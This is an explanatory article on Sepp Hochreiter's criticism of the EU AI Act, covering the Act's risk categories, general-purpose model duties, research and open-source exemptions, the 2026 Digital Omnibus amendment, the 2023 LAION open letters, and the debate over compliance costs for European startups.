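# Sepp Hochreiter's criticism of the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

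## Who Hochreiter is and what the AI Act requires

Sepp Hochreiter is a German computer scientist at Johannes Kepler University (JKU) in Linz, Austria, and co-inventor of long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network for speech, text and other sequences. He has made few public statements about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, but they include criticism both before and after it became law. In 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the text, he backed open letters against parts of it. He was still criticising it in August 2026, two years after it entered into force. The EU amended the law shortly before his latest remarks.

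### A researcher with a company

An LSTM processes a sequence one step at a time and learns which information to keep over many steps. Hochreiter developed the idea in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich and published the main paper with Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997. He has led JKU's Institute for Machine Learning since 2018 and also directs the university's LIT AI Lab and the Linz unit of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers.

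In 2024 he cofounded NXAI, a Linz company that builds on xLSTM, a newer version of his architecture. Hochreiter told Klein, in *Sepp Hochreiter on building Europe’s AI future*, that NXAI's models handle human language and time series, the streams of measurements from machines and industrial processes. He described uses in optimising industrial processes and the flow of goods, and in robots that run small models on board.

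Hochreiter speaks both as a researcher and as a founder of NXAI, a company the law may affect. NXAI could come under the Act's rules for general-purpose models if it offers a broad language model, or under the rules for high-risk systems if its software has a safety role in a machine. If its software only tunes a production line, hardly any of the Act may apply. Running a small firm shows him what compliance involves, so his views on the rules deserve attention, but they need support from other evidence because lighter rules would suit his company.

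### Four levels of risk

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. It mostly regulates uses of AI rather than techniques, so the same neural network can be heavily regulated in one product and carry no obligations in another.

RTR's *FAQ*, from the Austrian communications regulator, lists four levels of risk. The highest covers practices that Article 5 bans, such as offering an app that makes realistic nude images of identifiable people without their consent. The next covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chatbots are typically limited risk, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, is minimal risk and carries almost no duties apart from companies' general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI (Article 4).

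The AI Act places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk systems. A system can qualify in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law requires an outside body to assess that product. This includes many medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and biometric identification. Under Article 6(3), a system on that list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but its provider must document the reasoning and register the system. Listed systems that build profiles of people are always high-risk.

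A company that sells a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation and keep records. It must give users adequate information, build in human oversight and reach a suitable standard of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also have a quality management system (Article 17) and put the product through a conformity assessment (Article 43) before selling it. Much of this is familiar to a large manufacturer of medical devices, but it may all be new to a software startup.

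### General-purpose models

A model that can translate, draft letters and write code has no single use to classify. The Act therefore has a separate chapter, Chapter V, for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, contains four main duties. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the authorities on request;
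- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who opt out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

A provider can show that it complies by following a code of practice. A provider that chooses not to follow one must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

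The Act places more duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these providers must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report incidents. Article 55 adds model evaluations and cybersecurity. These duties concern developers of the largest models, and a company that works on small, efficient ones would normally be far below the threshold.

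### Who has to comply, and what a breach costs

Most duties fall on the provider. Article 3(3) defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether for a fee or for free. An American or Chinese company that sells in the EU has the same duties as an Austrian one. A business that only uses an AI system is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

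A company can become a model provider without selling a model. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission explains that a developer that builds a model into its own commercial product has also placed the model on the market. Purely internal processes are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

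Under Article 99, fines can reach EUR 35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, EUR 15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches, and EUR 7.5 million or 1 percent for giving authorities false or misleading information. For large companies, the limit is the higher figure in each pair. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), broadly firms with fewer than 250 employees, it is the lower one, under Article 99(6) in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. A startup with EUR 10 million in turnover that neglected its duties for high-risk systems would therefore risk a fine of at most EUR 300,000.

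RTR describes the lower ceiling on fines as covering every category of breach, but Article 99(6) mentions only fines under Article 99, and the Commission fines providers of general-purpose models under Article 101. A small company with its own general-purpose model therefore probably can't count on the lower ceiling.

### Exemptions for research and open source

Article 2(6) of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts any system or model developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it reaches the market, including commercial projects, but the Act still covers tests in real-world conditions. In the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives respect for the freedom of science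 as a reason for excluding scientific research.

A university group can therefore train a model, experiment on it and write papers about it without AI Act paperwork. The exemption ends when somebody takes the result to market. If JKU researchers developed a model and NXAI sold it, the Act would apply to NXAI from that point, and the company might have to reconstruct documentation that nobody kept during the research. This makes the exemption less useful to scientists who also want to found a company.

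According to DATUREX's *Art. 2 AI Act*, Article 2(12) exempts finished AI systems released under a free and open-source licence from the Act's duties, unless they are high-risk, banned or require a transparency notice. The exemption for general-purpose models is narrower. Article 53(2) removes the two documentation duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model and the developer publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use. The duties to have a copyright policy and summarise the training content still apply. Models with systemic risk get no exemption.

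### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 and reached an informal agreement with the Council, which represents the member states, on 9 December, according to European Sources Online. Parliament formally approved the Act in March 2024, and the Council did so in May. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages, and the EU has since moved several of the dates.

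| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
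| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The rules that began to apply in August 2026 thus mostly concerned disclosure and enforcement. In *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*, a report for the German newspaper taz, Bergt (2026) told readers to expect recognisable markings on AI-generated content and notices when they talk to a chatbot or an automated hotline. Companies whose generative systems were on the market before August had until 2 December to mark their output in a form that machines can detect.

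The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were also due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed this amendment on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, only days before the old deadline, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the amendment's preamble, the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and the national authorities were both late, which made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". On this narrow point the EU's lawmakers agree with critics of the Act, though they blame slow implementation and say the level of protection should stay the same.

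The Omnibus also makes several duties lighter for small companies:

- SMEs, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may submit technical documentation for high-risk systems on a simplified form (Article 11(1)).
- The quality management system must be in proportion to the size of the company (Article 17(2)). SMEs may meet parts of it in a simplified way (Article 63), an option that only microenterprises had before.
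- Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or with others. This is a supervised setting in which companies can develop and test a system before selling it. The Commission's AI Office may open one at EU level, with priority access for smaller firms (Article 57).

Article 63 allows a simplified quality system only for SMEs without "partner" or "linked" enterprises, so a startup in which an industrial group holds a large stake may not qualify. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on which parts of the system a firm may simplify.

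In a further concession to industrial AI, software used only for performance optimisation, automation or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1a) and (1b)). Much of what Hochreiter describes as NXAI's business sounds exempt, but a model that keeps a robot from hitting a worker would not be. For machinery, the Omnibus moves the detailed AI requirements from the Act to the EU's machinery regulation, where the Commission must write equivalent ones to apply by 2 August 2028.

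The Act also gives existing products a grace period. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant deadline can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design (Article 111(2)). Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The rule helps firms with a finished product more than firms still developing one. It also discourages design changes, which is awkward in a field where models change every few months.

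The Omnibus left the exemptions for research and open source and the four duties in Article 53 unchanged, but it changed the high-risk rules substantially. When Hochreiter criticised the Act in August 2026, the high-risk duties were still at least sixteen months from applying to any company. Any cost they had caused by then came from preparing for them, or from decisions that founders and investors made expecting them.

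## The 2023 open letters to European lawmakers

Hochreiter told Judex, in an interview for the Austrian business magazine *trend* (*KI-Forscher Hochreiter*, 2026), that he had exchanged a great many emails with members of the European Parliament when the AI Act was at a very early stage. He said that they had "no idea" what AI was or what it could do, and that the text contained, and still contains, many things he found inadequate.

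This is his own recollection, several years after the events. He didn't name the MEPs, give dates or say what he had asked for, and no record of the emails from the time seems to be public. The MEPs did have some access to experts. According to Hahn's *Top researchers on the AI Act*, a report for the German technology site heise, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, spoke at a parliamentary hearing on the Act in March 2022. One of Hahn's interviewees said Tegmark had pushed for strict regulation. So some of what Hochreiter saw as ignorance may have been agreement with other experts, though one hearing is little evidence of how well MEPs understood the subject.

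In 2023 Hochreiter supported two open letters to the European Parliament from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes AI datasets and models. There is no sign that he helped draft them, so the wording is LAION's. Both letters predate NXAI, which gave him a commercial interest in lighter rules. LAION had its own interest, since rules for open models would directly affect its work.

### The letter of April 2023

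LAION announced the first letter in *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* on 28 April 2023 and sent it to about nine MEPs. Hochreiter is listed as a supporter, with the description "JKU Linz, Inventor of LSTM Networks". Other supporters include Schmidhuber, ELLIS and the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), which represents more than 400 companies.

The Parliament's negotiators had just agreed on a draft position. Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023), a commentary published four days after the letter, predicted that the draft would exempt most open-source components but not foundation models, the usual term in 2023 for what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Hahn writes that the first draft of the Act exempted research and open source but that later versions did not. Open Future disagrees, and the Commission's 2021 proposal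 had no such exemption.

LAION begins *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* with the benefits of open-source AI. Outsiders can audit a model and find its flaws when the data, code and weights are public. Small companies can build on it instead of buying from a few large firms. An organisation with sensitive data, such as a hospital, can adapt the model without sharing that data.

LAION then discussed how open models spread. Once a developer has published a model, people with no formal relationship to the developer can inspect and change it. Developers publish models to allow this, but it fits badly with rules written for companies that sell a finished product. LAION argued that developing open foundation models in Europe could become "difficult or impossible" if the Act treated every foundation model as high-risk.

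In its letter, LAION didn't specify which duties would cause the harm or mention monitoring how others use a model. Still, the duty to manage a high-risk system's risks throughout its life is a likely candidate. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it, but a university group that has published a model's weights online doesn't know who is running them and can't recall them. If the law held the group responsible for every later use, its safest choice would be not to publish.

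LAION argued that strict rules would help large firms with closed models. It warned that open projects would give up, investment would move overseas and European researchers would lose the chance to study important models. Europe would then depend on "a handful of foreign and proprietary firms" for basic technology.

The supporters saw this as a security risk, partly because independent researchers find vulnerabilities faster when they can examine a model. They also saw a political risk. Hahn explains that a European manufacturer that uses AI through an American company's interface depends on that company's goodwill and on foreign law, even if the servers are in the EU. LAION warned that Europe might pass a "point-of-no-return" and become a mere consumer of AI.

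The letter made three recommendations:

- The Act should make it reasonably possible for open-source research and development to comply. Where appropriate, it should exempt open-source models from rules intended for closed models that companies offer as a service.
- Rules for foundation models should be proportional to their actual risk, so that small, specialised and local models remain possible. The Parliament should also reconsider its "vague" definition of general-purpose AI.
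- The EU should build large public supercomputing facilities, where researchers can study open-source foundation models and test the highest-risk systems in a secure sandbox.

The signatories did not reject regulation. LAION wrote that "we champion AI oversight", and Hahn reports that the supporters welcomed high-risk status for social scoring and facial recognition.

LAION was criticizing a harsher rule than the one the Parliament adopted that June, which gave foundation models a separate list of duties (Article 28b) instead of classifying them all as high-risk. The worry had some basis in April, however, because a proposal to put general-purpose AI in the high-risk category had been under discussion. The case for safety through openness is incomplete, because publishing a model helps people who want to remove its safeguards as much as those who want to repair it, and the developer can't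 withdraw it afterwards.

The request for supercomputers may have mattered more than either of the legal requests. Hahn cites estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for several weeks on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at one site. Splitting the training across five sites would make it at least ten times slower, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. LAION co-founder Christoph Schuhmann estimated that such a machine would cost around EUR 2 billion and wanted Europe to plan for about 100,000 chips.

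LAION had already started a petition that month for a public research facility, as Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) describes. It collected 3,627 signatures, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases new open source models and calls for EU regulations*. An exemption from the AI Act could not have supplied EUR 2 billion, and by LAION's own figures, European developers who wanted to match GPT-4 lacked money and machines before they faced a legal obstacle.

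### The letter of September 2023

LAION published the second letter on 21 September 2023, according to its announcement, *Towards a Transparent AI Future*. The letter, *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, is undated. By September 2023, the Parliament had adopted its position and was negotiating with the Council.

Hochreiter's support for this letter is less direct. He appears only as one of nine people in the ELLIS board's entry, while Schmidhuber and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, have their own entries. ELLIS lists both LAION letters among the statements it supported. A board member can support a joint statement without agreeing with every sentence, so this letter is weaker evidence of his personal views than the one in April.

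It repeats the arguments about security, small companies and sovereignty and adds two more. Scientists can reproduce experiments on an open model, which they can't do if a company controls access and may change the model at any time. Sharing trained models also saves energy, because companies don't each have to train a similar model from scratch.

LAION wanted the law to "distinctly" favour open-source models over closed ones. Companies would get incentives to release their foundation models openly but could keep the rights to versions they had fine-tuned for particular industries. The proposal suited Meta. The Decoder points out that Meta was already doing something similar with its Llama models, while Google, OpenAI and Microsoft kept theirs closed.

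LAION's other main request was to regulate the use of AI rather than the algorithms. The same language model can summarise a newspaper or rank job applicants. On this view, the law should regulate the company that ranks applicants, because a mistake can keep someone from getting a job, and mostly leave alone the researchers who published the model. Much of the Act already regulated AI by its use.

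A law that covered only uses would not deal well with flaws that arise in training. If a model readily explains how to make a weapon, every application built on it may inherit the problem. A small company that buys access to a closed model can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, yet it would carry most of the legal burden under such a law. Open Future, which was sympathetic to LAION, had already made a related objection in May, arguing that some risks of foundation models "cannot be fully addressed at the application level" and that developers have to address them during research and development.

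LAION itself had accepted some duties for models. In July it joined several other organisations in a paper that Creative Commons presented in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023). EleutherAI lists the paper's five requests, one of which was for "proportional requirements" for foundation models, with different treatment for open-source ones. Such a request is easier to turn into law than a general preference for regulating uses. Nothing suggests that Hochreiter signed the paper.

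### The case for binding rules

By November 2023 the negotiators were arguing about whether the law should bind developers of foundation models at all. Germany, France and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation", while the Parliament wanted obligations for every developer (German AI Association, 2023). Under the three governments' plan, developers would have followed codes of conduct instead of detailed legal duties.

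The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Public Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) defended the Parliament's position and compared the Act to the rules that made food, medicine and aircraft safer. It argued that if some governments made the rules for powerful models unenforceable, the only alternative would be self-regulation by a few large companies. The initiative said self-regulation had failed with social media and expected it to fail with AI for the same reasons.

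The statement is short and doesn't explain those reasons. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker gave one at a Science Media Center (2023) briefing on 7 December. He said that a company can leave a voluntary scheme when it loses interest, as Elon Musk had done with Twitter, and that the authorities then can't act against it.

The initiative was answering the three governments, not LAION, which had never asked for self-regulation. In the April letter, LAION accepted rules for foundation models in proportion to their risk, so the initiative's objection doesn't apply there, but it does apply to the September letter's general call to regulate uses rather than algorithms. If lawmakers had followed that advice for every model, OpenAI and Google, as well as LAION, would have escaped binding duties on their models.

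Both sides feared the power of a few large companies. The initiative wanted to restrain them by law, while LAION worried that the law would crush their smaller competitors. These aims are compatible if the heaviest duties apply only to the largest models, which is roughly what the negotiators agreed in December. The question also divided researchers close to Hochreiter. Two of the statement's supporters listed his university, JKU, as an affiliation.

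### The requests and the adopted law

The supporters got a good part of what they had asked for in April, but much less of what LAION added in September.

| Request | What the EU adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt open-source models from rules meant for closed services (April) | Open-source models are free of two of the four basic duties, but not if they pose systemic risk | Partly met |
| Make rules for foundation models proportional to risk (April) | A separate chapter with basic duties for all providers and heavier ones for models with systemic risk | Largely met |
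| Reconsider the definition of general-purpose AI (April) | The Act keeps the category and defines it by a model's wide range of tasks | Mostly refused |
| Build public supercomputers for open-source AI research (April) | A separate EU initiative to open existing supercomputers to AI startups | Partly met, outside the Act |
| Favour open-source models and reward their release (September) | Fewer duties, but no reward for companies that publish a model | Partly met |
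| Regulate uses and not algorithms (September) | High-risk rules mostly follow the use, but Chapter V regulates models | Partly met |

The open-source exemption leaves two duties in place, which matters to groups like LAION. The summary of training content should be easy for a project that already publishes its data. The copyright policy is harder for anyone who trains on text and images from the web, because the developer has to find and respect rights holders' opt-outs.

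Hochreiter was apparently not satisfied. In *KI* (2024), slides for a talk in May of that year, the law professor Forgó lists among "Hochreiter's points" that the Act treats foundation models as a risk even when they are open source. This is Forgó's summary, not a quotation. Forgó responds with the text of the exemptions and then notes their limits. The objection describes the law accurately for models with systemic risk but is misleading for small open models.

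On proportionality, the Act avoids the result LAION feared most, because it doesn't automatically classify foundation models as high-risk. Its computing threshold for systemic risk, which Forgó jokingly calls the "Lex Anti-OpenAI", spares small and specialised models the heaviest duties. But the threshold is a crude measure. LAION had written in April that a system's risk also depends on its data and intended application, and the number of calculations in training is a poor guide to either.

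The request furthest outside the scope of the AI Act was LAION's call for large new computing facilities for the whole research community. According to *Compute for Good*, a report on public computing, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced in her 2023 State of the Union speech that the EU would open its high-performance computers to AI startups. This met only part of the need, since it offered startups access to existing machines.

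In November 2025, LAION signed another open letter, which urged President Macron, Chancellor Merz and von der Leyen to use open source as a "key enabler" of European digital sovereignty. The German AI Association also signed the letter, which the Open Source Initiative published as *Open letter* (2025).

It is uncertain how much the letters' supporters influenced the final text. Companies, other open-source groups and three large member states were also pressing for lighter rules on foundation models, and no public evidence connects a particular change to either letter. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) had softened its tone by the time the Act was adopted. In June 2023, its *Pressemitteilung zur Abstimmung zum AI Act im Europäischen Parlament* (2023) blamed the Parliament's position on an "unfounded and disproportionate fear" of new technology. In March 2024, its *Plenarabstimmung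 des AI Acts im Europaparlament* (2024) called the adopted law a compromise with acceptable elements, but still objected to the definition of AI and warned that poor implementation could turn the Act into a "bureaucracy monster".

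## The argument about European startups and researchers, 2024 to 2026

Between the adoption of the AI Act in 2024 and the summer of 2026, Hochreiter often discussed why Europe trails the United States and China in AI, mostly citing money, computing power and staff. There is only one known statement from 2024 or 2025 in which he blames the Act for holding back a European developer, and it is second-hand.

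### OpenAI's head start

In his slides of May 2024, Forgó attributes to Hochreiter the view that the Act keeps Hochreiter's model from competing with OpenAI's. According to this argument, OpenAI's models were already on the market, but from 2025 Hochreiter would no longer be allowed to release his. Forgó also lists Hochreiter's complaint that the Act's definition of AI had gone "completely wrong", which Hochreiter raised again in 2026.

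The point about OpenAI is legally mistaken. The Act doesn't forbid new general-purpose models. It gave OpenAI up to two extra years to bring its existing models into compliance, but every model the company released from August 2025 had to comply immediately. A company that replaces its models every few months soon gets little benefit from the extra time.

Hochreiter may have meant that a small team couldn't finish the paperwork in time. That would have been a fair worry in May 2024, because the code of practice didn't exist yet. But that worry is about the burden of compliance rather than what the law allows, and it is unclear from Forgó's one-line summary which of the two Hochreiter meant.

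### Money, computers and staff

At the first TEDAI Vienna, an AI conference in 2024, Hochreiter called for closer cooperation between universities and industry, citing Switzerland and Amsterdam as places where it already works. Digital Journal's *Two experts' take on Europe's next steps in AI innovation* presents this as an answer to worries about the AI Act, but the connection seems to be the contributor's own. The article paraphrases Hochreiter and attributes no opinion on the law to him.

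His complaints about capital are easier to document. In November 2024 NXAI hoped to raise EUR 100 million by early 2025, according to Invest in Austria's *NXAI* (2024). In *KI-Professor Hochreiter* (Ertl, 2026), an August 2026 interview with the Austrian newspaper Kurier, Hochreiter said the company was looking for EUR 50 million and struggling to find it in Europe. Americans had told him that 50 million was far too little and that he should start with 500 million. He said he could get American investors, but then the company would be in the United States.

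When Ertl asked him for the reason, Hochreiter blamed people's "mindset" rather than regulation. He said European pension funds put money into American venture capital funds instead of European companies, which he called crazy, and that savers prefer savings accounts.

Hochreiter's complaint about a lack of computing power is older. He had once asked for EUR 60 to 100 million for staff and computers at his university institute. He didn't get it, and he told Ertl that this led to the founding of NXAI, which immediately put 20 million into computing. When the Chinese startup DeepSeek presented a cheap and capable language model, he told the South Tyrolean news site stol.it that his side would have had the technology but "never the team or the computing resources" to devise and test such a model.

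Hochreiter's own answer to this shortage is technical. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, compares each new word with everything before it, so the work per word grows with the length of the text. Models of the LSTM family keep a memory of fixed size and learn what to drop from it, so the work per word stays about the same. The Japan Times (March 2025) reported that Hochreiter was interested in teaching models to forget efficiently, an approach it said needs far less money and computing power than OpenAI's or Mistral's.

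Hochreiter told Ertl that 3,000 students were enrolled in AI at his university, but that many graduates leave for Meta or Google. Pay is one reason. In an Austrian newspaper article about Hochreiter, Roithner writes that American tech companies offer AI experts salaries that in Europe sometimes only the heads of listed companies earn. Another reason is language, because many graduates come from abroad and would like to stay, but local firms work in German. Hochreiter also said that Google was building a team of 50 to copy and improve on what NXAI does.

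Hochreiter's interview with Klein does not mention regulation. He praised Linz for its talent and for industrial companies that "want to get involved", and advised founders to ignore naysayers. He was less cheerful with Ertl, saying that employees in those companies often resist a new model because they fear for their jobs. He also appealed to entrepreneurs in his speech on receiving the Wilhelm Exner Medal in November 2025, which the Wilhelm Exner Medal Foundation's *FEAR NOT! AI PIONEER SEPP HOCHREITER AWARDED THE WILHELM EXNER MEDAL* (2025) summed up as a call for courage, including from small firms.

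Hochreiter was wrong when he told Judex in August 2026 that the large language models are all in American and Chinese hands, because the French company Mistral develops them too. In May 2026 Mistral bought Emmi AI, a startup whose whole team had come from NXAI, and paid mostly in its own shares. Hochreiter told Ertl that "we" had held part of Emmi and now hold part of Mistral.

### What compliance costs a small firm

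The usual argument that the AI Act makes Europe less competitive is that much of the compliance cost is fixed and so burdens small firms more than large ones, that legal uncertainty deters investors, and that competitors in the United States and China face neither problem. Hochreiter is not known to have made the whole argument, although the LAION letters he supported in 2023 contained parts of it.

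A compliance cost of EUR 300,000 is 30 percent of annual turnover for a startup with a turnover of EUR 1 million, and 0.003 percent for a company with EUR 10 billion. Large companies have more products to document, so the real gap is narrower, but it would still be wide.

How big the bill will be is much less certain. The figures that critics had before the law passed came from Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which AI Austria, the KI Bundesverband and several other national AI organisations ran together. They questioned 113 startups about the draft Act. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reports these results:

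| Answer | Share of startups |
|---|---|
| Knew about the law before the survey | 65% |
| Would classify their own system as high-risk | nearly 33% |
| Unsure whether it is high-risk | 15% |
| Consider their system general-purpose AI | 45% |
| Expect costs of EUR 160,000 to 330,000 | 50% |
| Expect somewhat or much higher costs | about 20% |
| Don't know whether they could afford it | about 50% |
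| Expect their AI development to slow down | 51% |
| Consider leaving the EU or giving up AI | about 12% |
| Expect the law to help their business | nearly 16% |

The Commission's impact assessment had assumed that only 5 to 15 percent of systems would be high-risk. Either that estimate was too low or the startups overestimated how many of their own products would be high-risk, and there is reason to suspect at least some overestimation. A third of the startups hadn't known about the law until the survey. The startups also classified their products under a draft, and the Commission's original proposal lacked the final Act's exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk.

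The organisers also had a side in the debate. They warned in their report that Europe would lose its innovative power in AI, and they passed the results to members of the European Parliament. A founder who knows that lawmakers will read the answers has little reason to understate the costs. Companies that consider moving abroad also often stay.

To find out what the law costs, researchers would have to follow companies over several years and compare those with high-risk systems to similar ones without. Nobody could have done this by December 2026 for the most expensive duties, because they don't start until December 2027. Until then, even a well-run survey can only measure the costs founders expect and what they have already spent on preparation.

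In a later study, *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) looked at the causes of the burden rather than its size. They found that small firms struggle to work out which rules apply to them, because the AI Act comes on top of the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and cybersecurity, and a single product can fall under several of them. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's edition of the study, they held 15 semi-structured interviews and a workshop with companies, startups, associations and civil-society groups. Fifteen interviews can't establish how common a problem is, but they are more useful for identifying its causes. Hacker's involvement adds some weight to the findings, since he had argued in 2023 that voluntary rules were not enough.

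If the main problem is working out which rules apply, the relief for small firms described earlier only partly helps. Lower maximum fines and a shorter form are useful to a company that already knows it sells a high-risk system. Founders who don't know still have to pay a lawyer to find out, and may well learn that the Act requires almost nothing of them. That could easily be true of the uses Hochreiter described to Ertl, such as predicting sales so that goods don't spoil in a warehouse, or forecasting delays on Austria's western railway line.

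### Whether investors stay away

In June 2025, dozens of startups and investors, including the AI companies Synthesia and Lovable, asked the EU to pause the rollout of the Act. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) quotes their fear of a "rushed ticking time bomb". In another Sifted article, a critic of the law imagines telling an investor that a startup needs a million dollars just to understand what is going on, and says the investor would rather spend that money in the United States.

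In the 2022 survey, nearly three-quarters of the venture capital funds expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive, but the survey's figures are shaky. ActuIA counts seven funds, while the law firm Burges Salmon gives answers out of 15, with nine saying they would focus on low-risk AI and two on high-risk startups. ActuIA also reports that 15.8 percent planned to invest more in EU startups, a share that is impossible with either seven or 15 funds. The survey covered only a few investors, who were predicting their own behaviour under a law that lawmakers then rewrote.

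Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026) reports, from figures by the venture capital firm Atomico, that investment in European startups rose to USD 81 billion, but it names the concentration of capital as a problem. One example of that concentration is Mistral, which raised EUR 3 billion in September 2026 in a record round with Samsung, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI erhält drei Milliarden Euro in Rekordrunde mit Samsung* (2026). Mistral develops general-purpose models, so investors were willing to put a great deal of money into a company that the Act regulates.

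This counts against the idea that the Act keeps investors out of European AI altogether. It is weaker evidence about a company like NXAI, which was looking for a sixtieth of Mistral's sum. Investors who worry about the law may prefer large developers to small ones because large developers can hire a compliance department. Investors may equally prefer them because they are already successful. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations or show how much investment there would have been without the Act.

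Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and former Meta executive, dislikes the law and called it a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT. Yet he too thinks Europe's problem is capital and a fragmented market, according to *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026). His view on capital matches what Hochreiter told Ertl.

### What American and Chinese competitors face

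Anyone who sells AI in the EU has to follow the Act, so the claim that foreign rivals escape the rules is the weakest part of the competitive argument. *AI in Europe*, an interview from Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, compares this to imported goods, which have to meet the same European safety standards as other products.

American companies are adapting to the Act. In August 2026 Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt that Anthropic had started to watermark its models' text to comply with it. The method slightly shifts the model's choice of words, in a pattern that software can detect later. Masnick thinks the requirement is a mistake and will burden people who use AI properly. If he is right about the burden, it also falls on customers of an American company.

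Foreign companies still have one advantage. An American startup can sell at home for years and deal with the AI Act once it has the revenue to pay for lawyers, whereas an Austrian startup's home market is the EU, where the Act applies from its first sale.

How much this matters depends on the rules at home. LAION's founders told Hahn in 2023 that China, Russia and the United States would not restrict themselves as much as the EU. This prediction has largely held for the United States. By December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI, and Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) describes the American approach as fragmented and state by state. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety framework and report serious incidents, but its main duties don't apply to small companies. According to Uuk (2026) in *The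 EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the federal government also opposes international rules because it fears they would harm innovation.

China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have held companies responsible for what their public chatbots produce. Services that could sway public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Labelling of AI-generated content became mandatory in September 2025. A Chinese chatbot startup is therefore accountable to the state for its content in a way that no European one is. But the interim measures don't cover AI that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they would hardly affect a Chinese company competing with NXAI in industrial AI.

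### Red tape and trust

Defenders of the Act say that a single law helps startups. Without it, each of the 27 member states could write its own AI rules, and a company selling across Europe would have to learn all of them. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) calls the industry's campaign against AI safeguards a "red herring" and blames the bureaucracy startups face when they expand into other member states. This explanation fits Clegg's complaint about a fragmented market. But complying with the Act still costs money, and a startup can struggle with both the Act's paperwork and the paperwork of expanding.

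EU officials argue that regulation helps innovation. Magnus Brunner, the Austrian commissioner for internal affairs, told Axios that the Act provides the "guardrails" needed to build trust. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy, made a similar case, according to Uuk. Customers such as hospitals may be more willing to buy from a supplier that has passed an assessment. But neither official offered figures, and in the 2022 survey fewer than one in six startups expected the law to help their business.

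Civil-society groups, including the network European Digital Rights, opposed the Digital Omnibus because they saw it as a loss of protection for people whom AI systems judge, such as job applicants. A delay that saves a startup money also makes applicants rejected by faulty software wait longer for the Act's safeguards. Surveys of founders do not cover this effect on applicants.

### The effect on university research

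Hochreiter says his institute lacks computing capacity and salaries high enough to keep people from leaving. The Act causes neither shortage, and its research exemptions cover ordinary academic work. The difficulty arises from how he deals with these shortages. He told Ertl that he has placed some of his staff in the company so that he can keep them and use more computing power.

The Act's main research exemption applies only if scientific research is a model's "sole" purpose. That is hard to argue if a university group trains the model while NXAI pays some of the group's members and plans a product. The group could still rely on the exemption for development before a product reaches the market, so the Act wouldn't stop the project.

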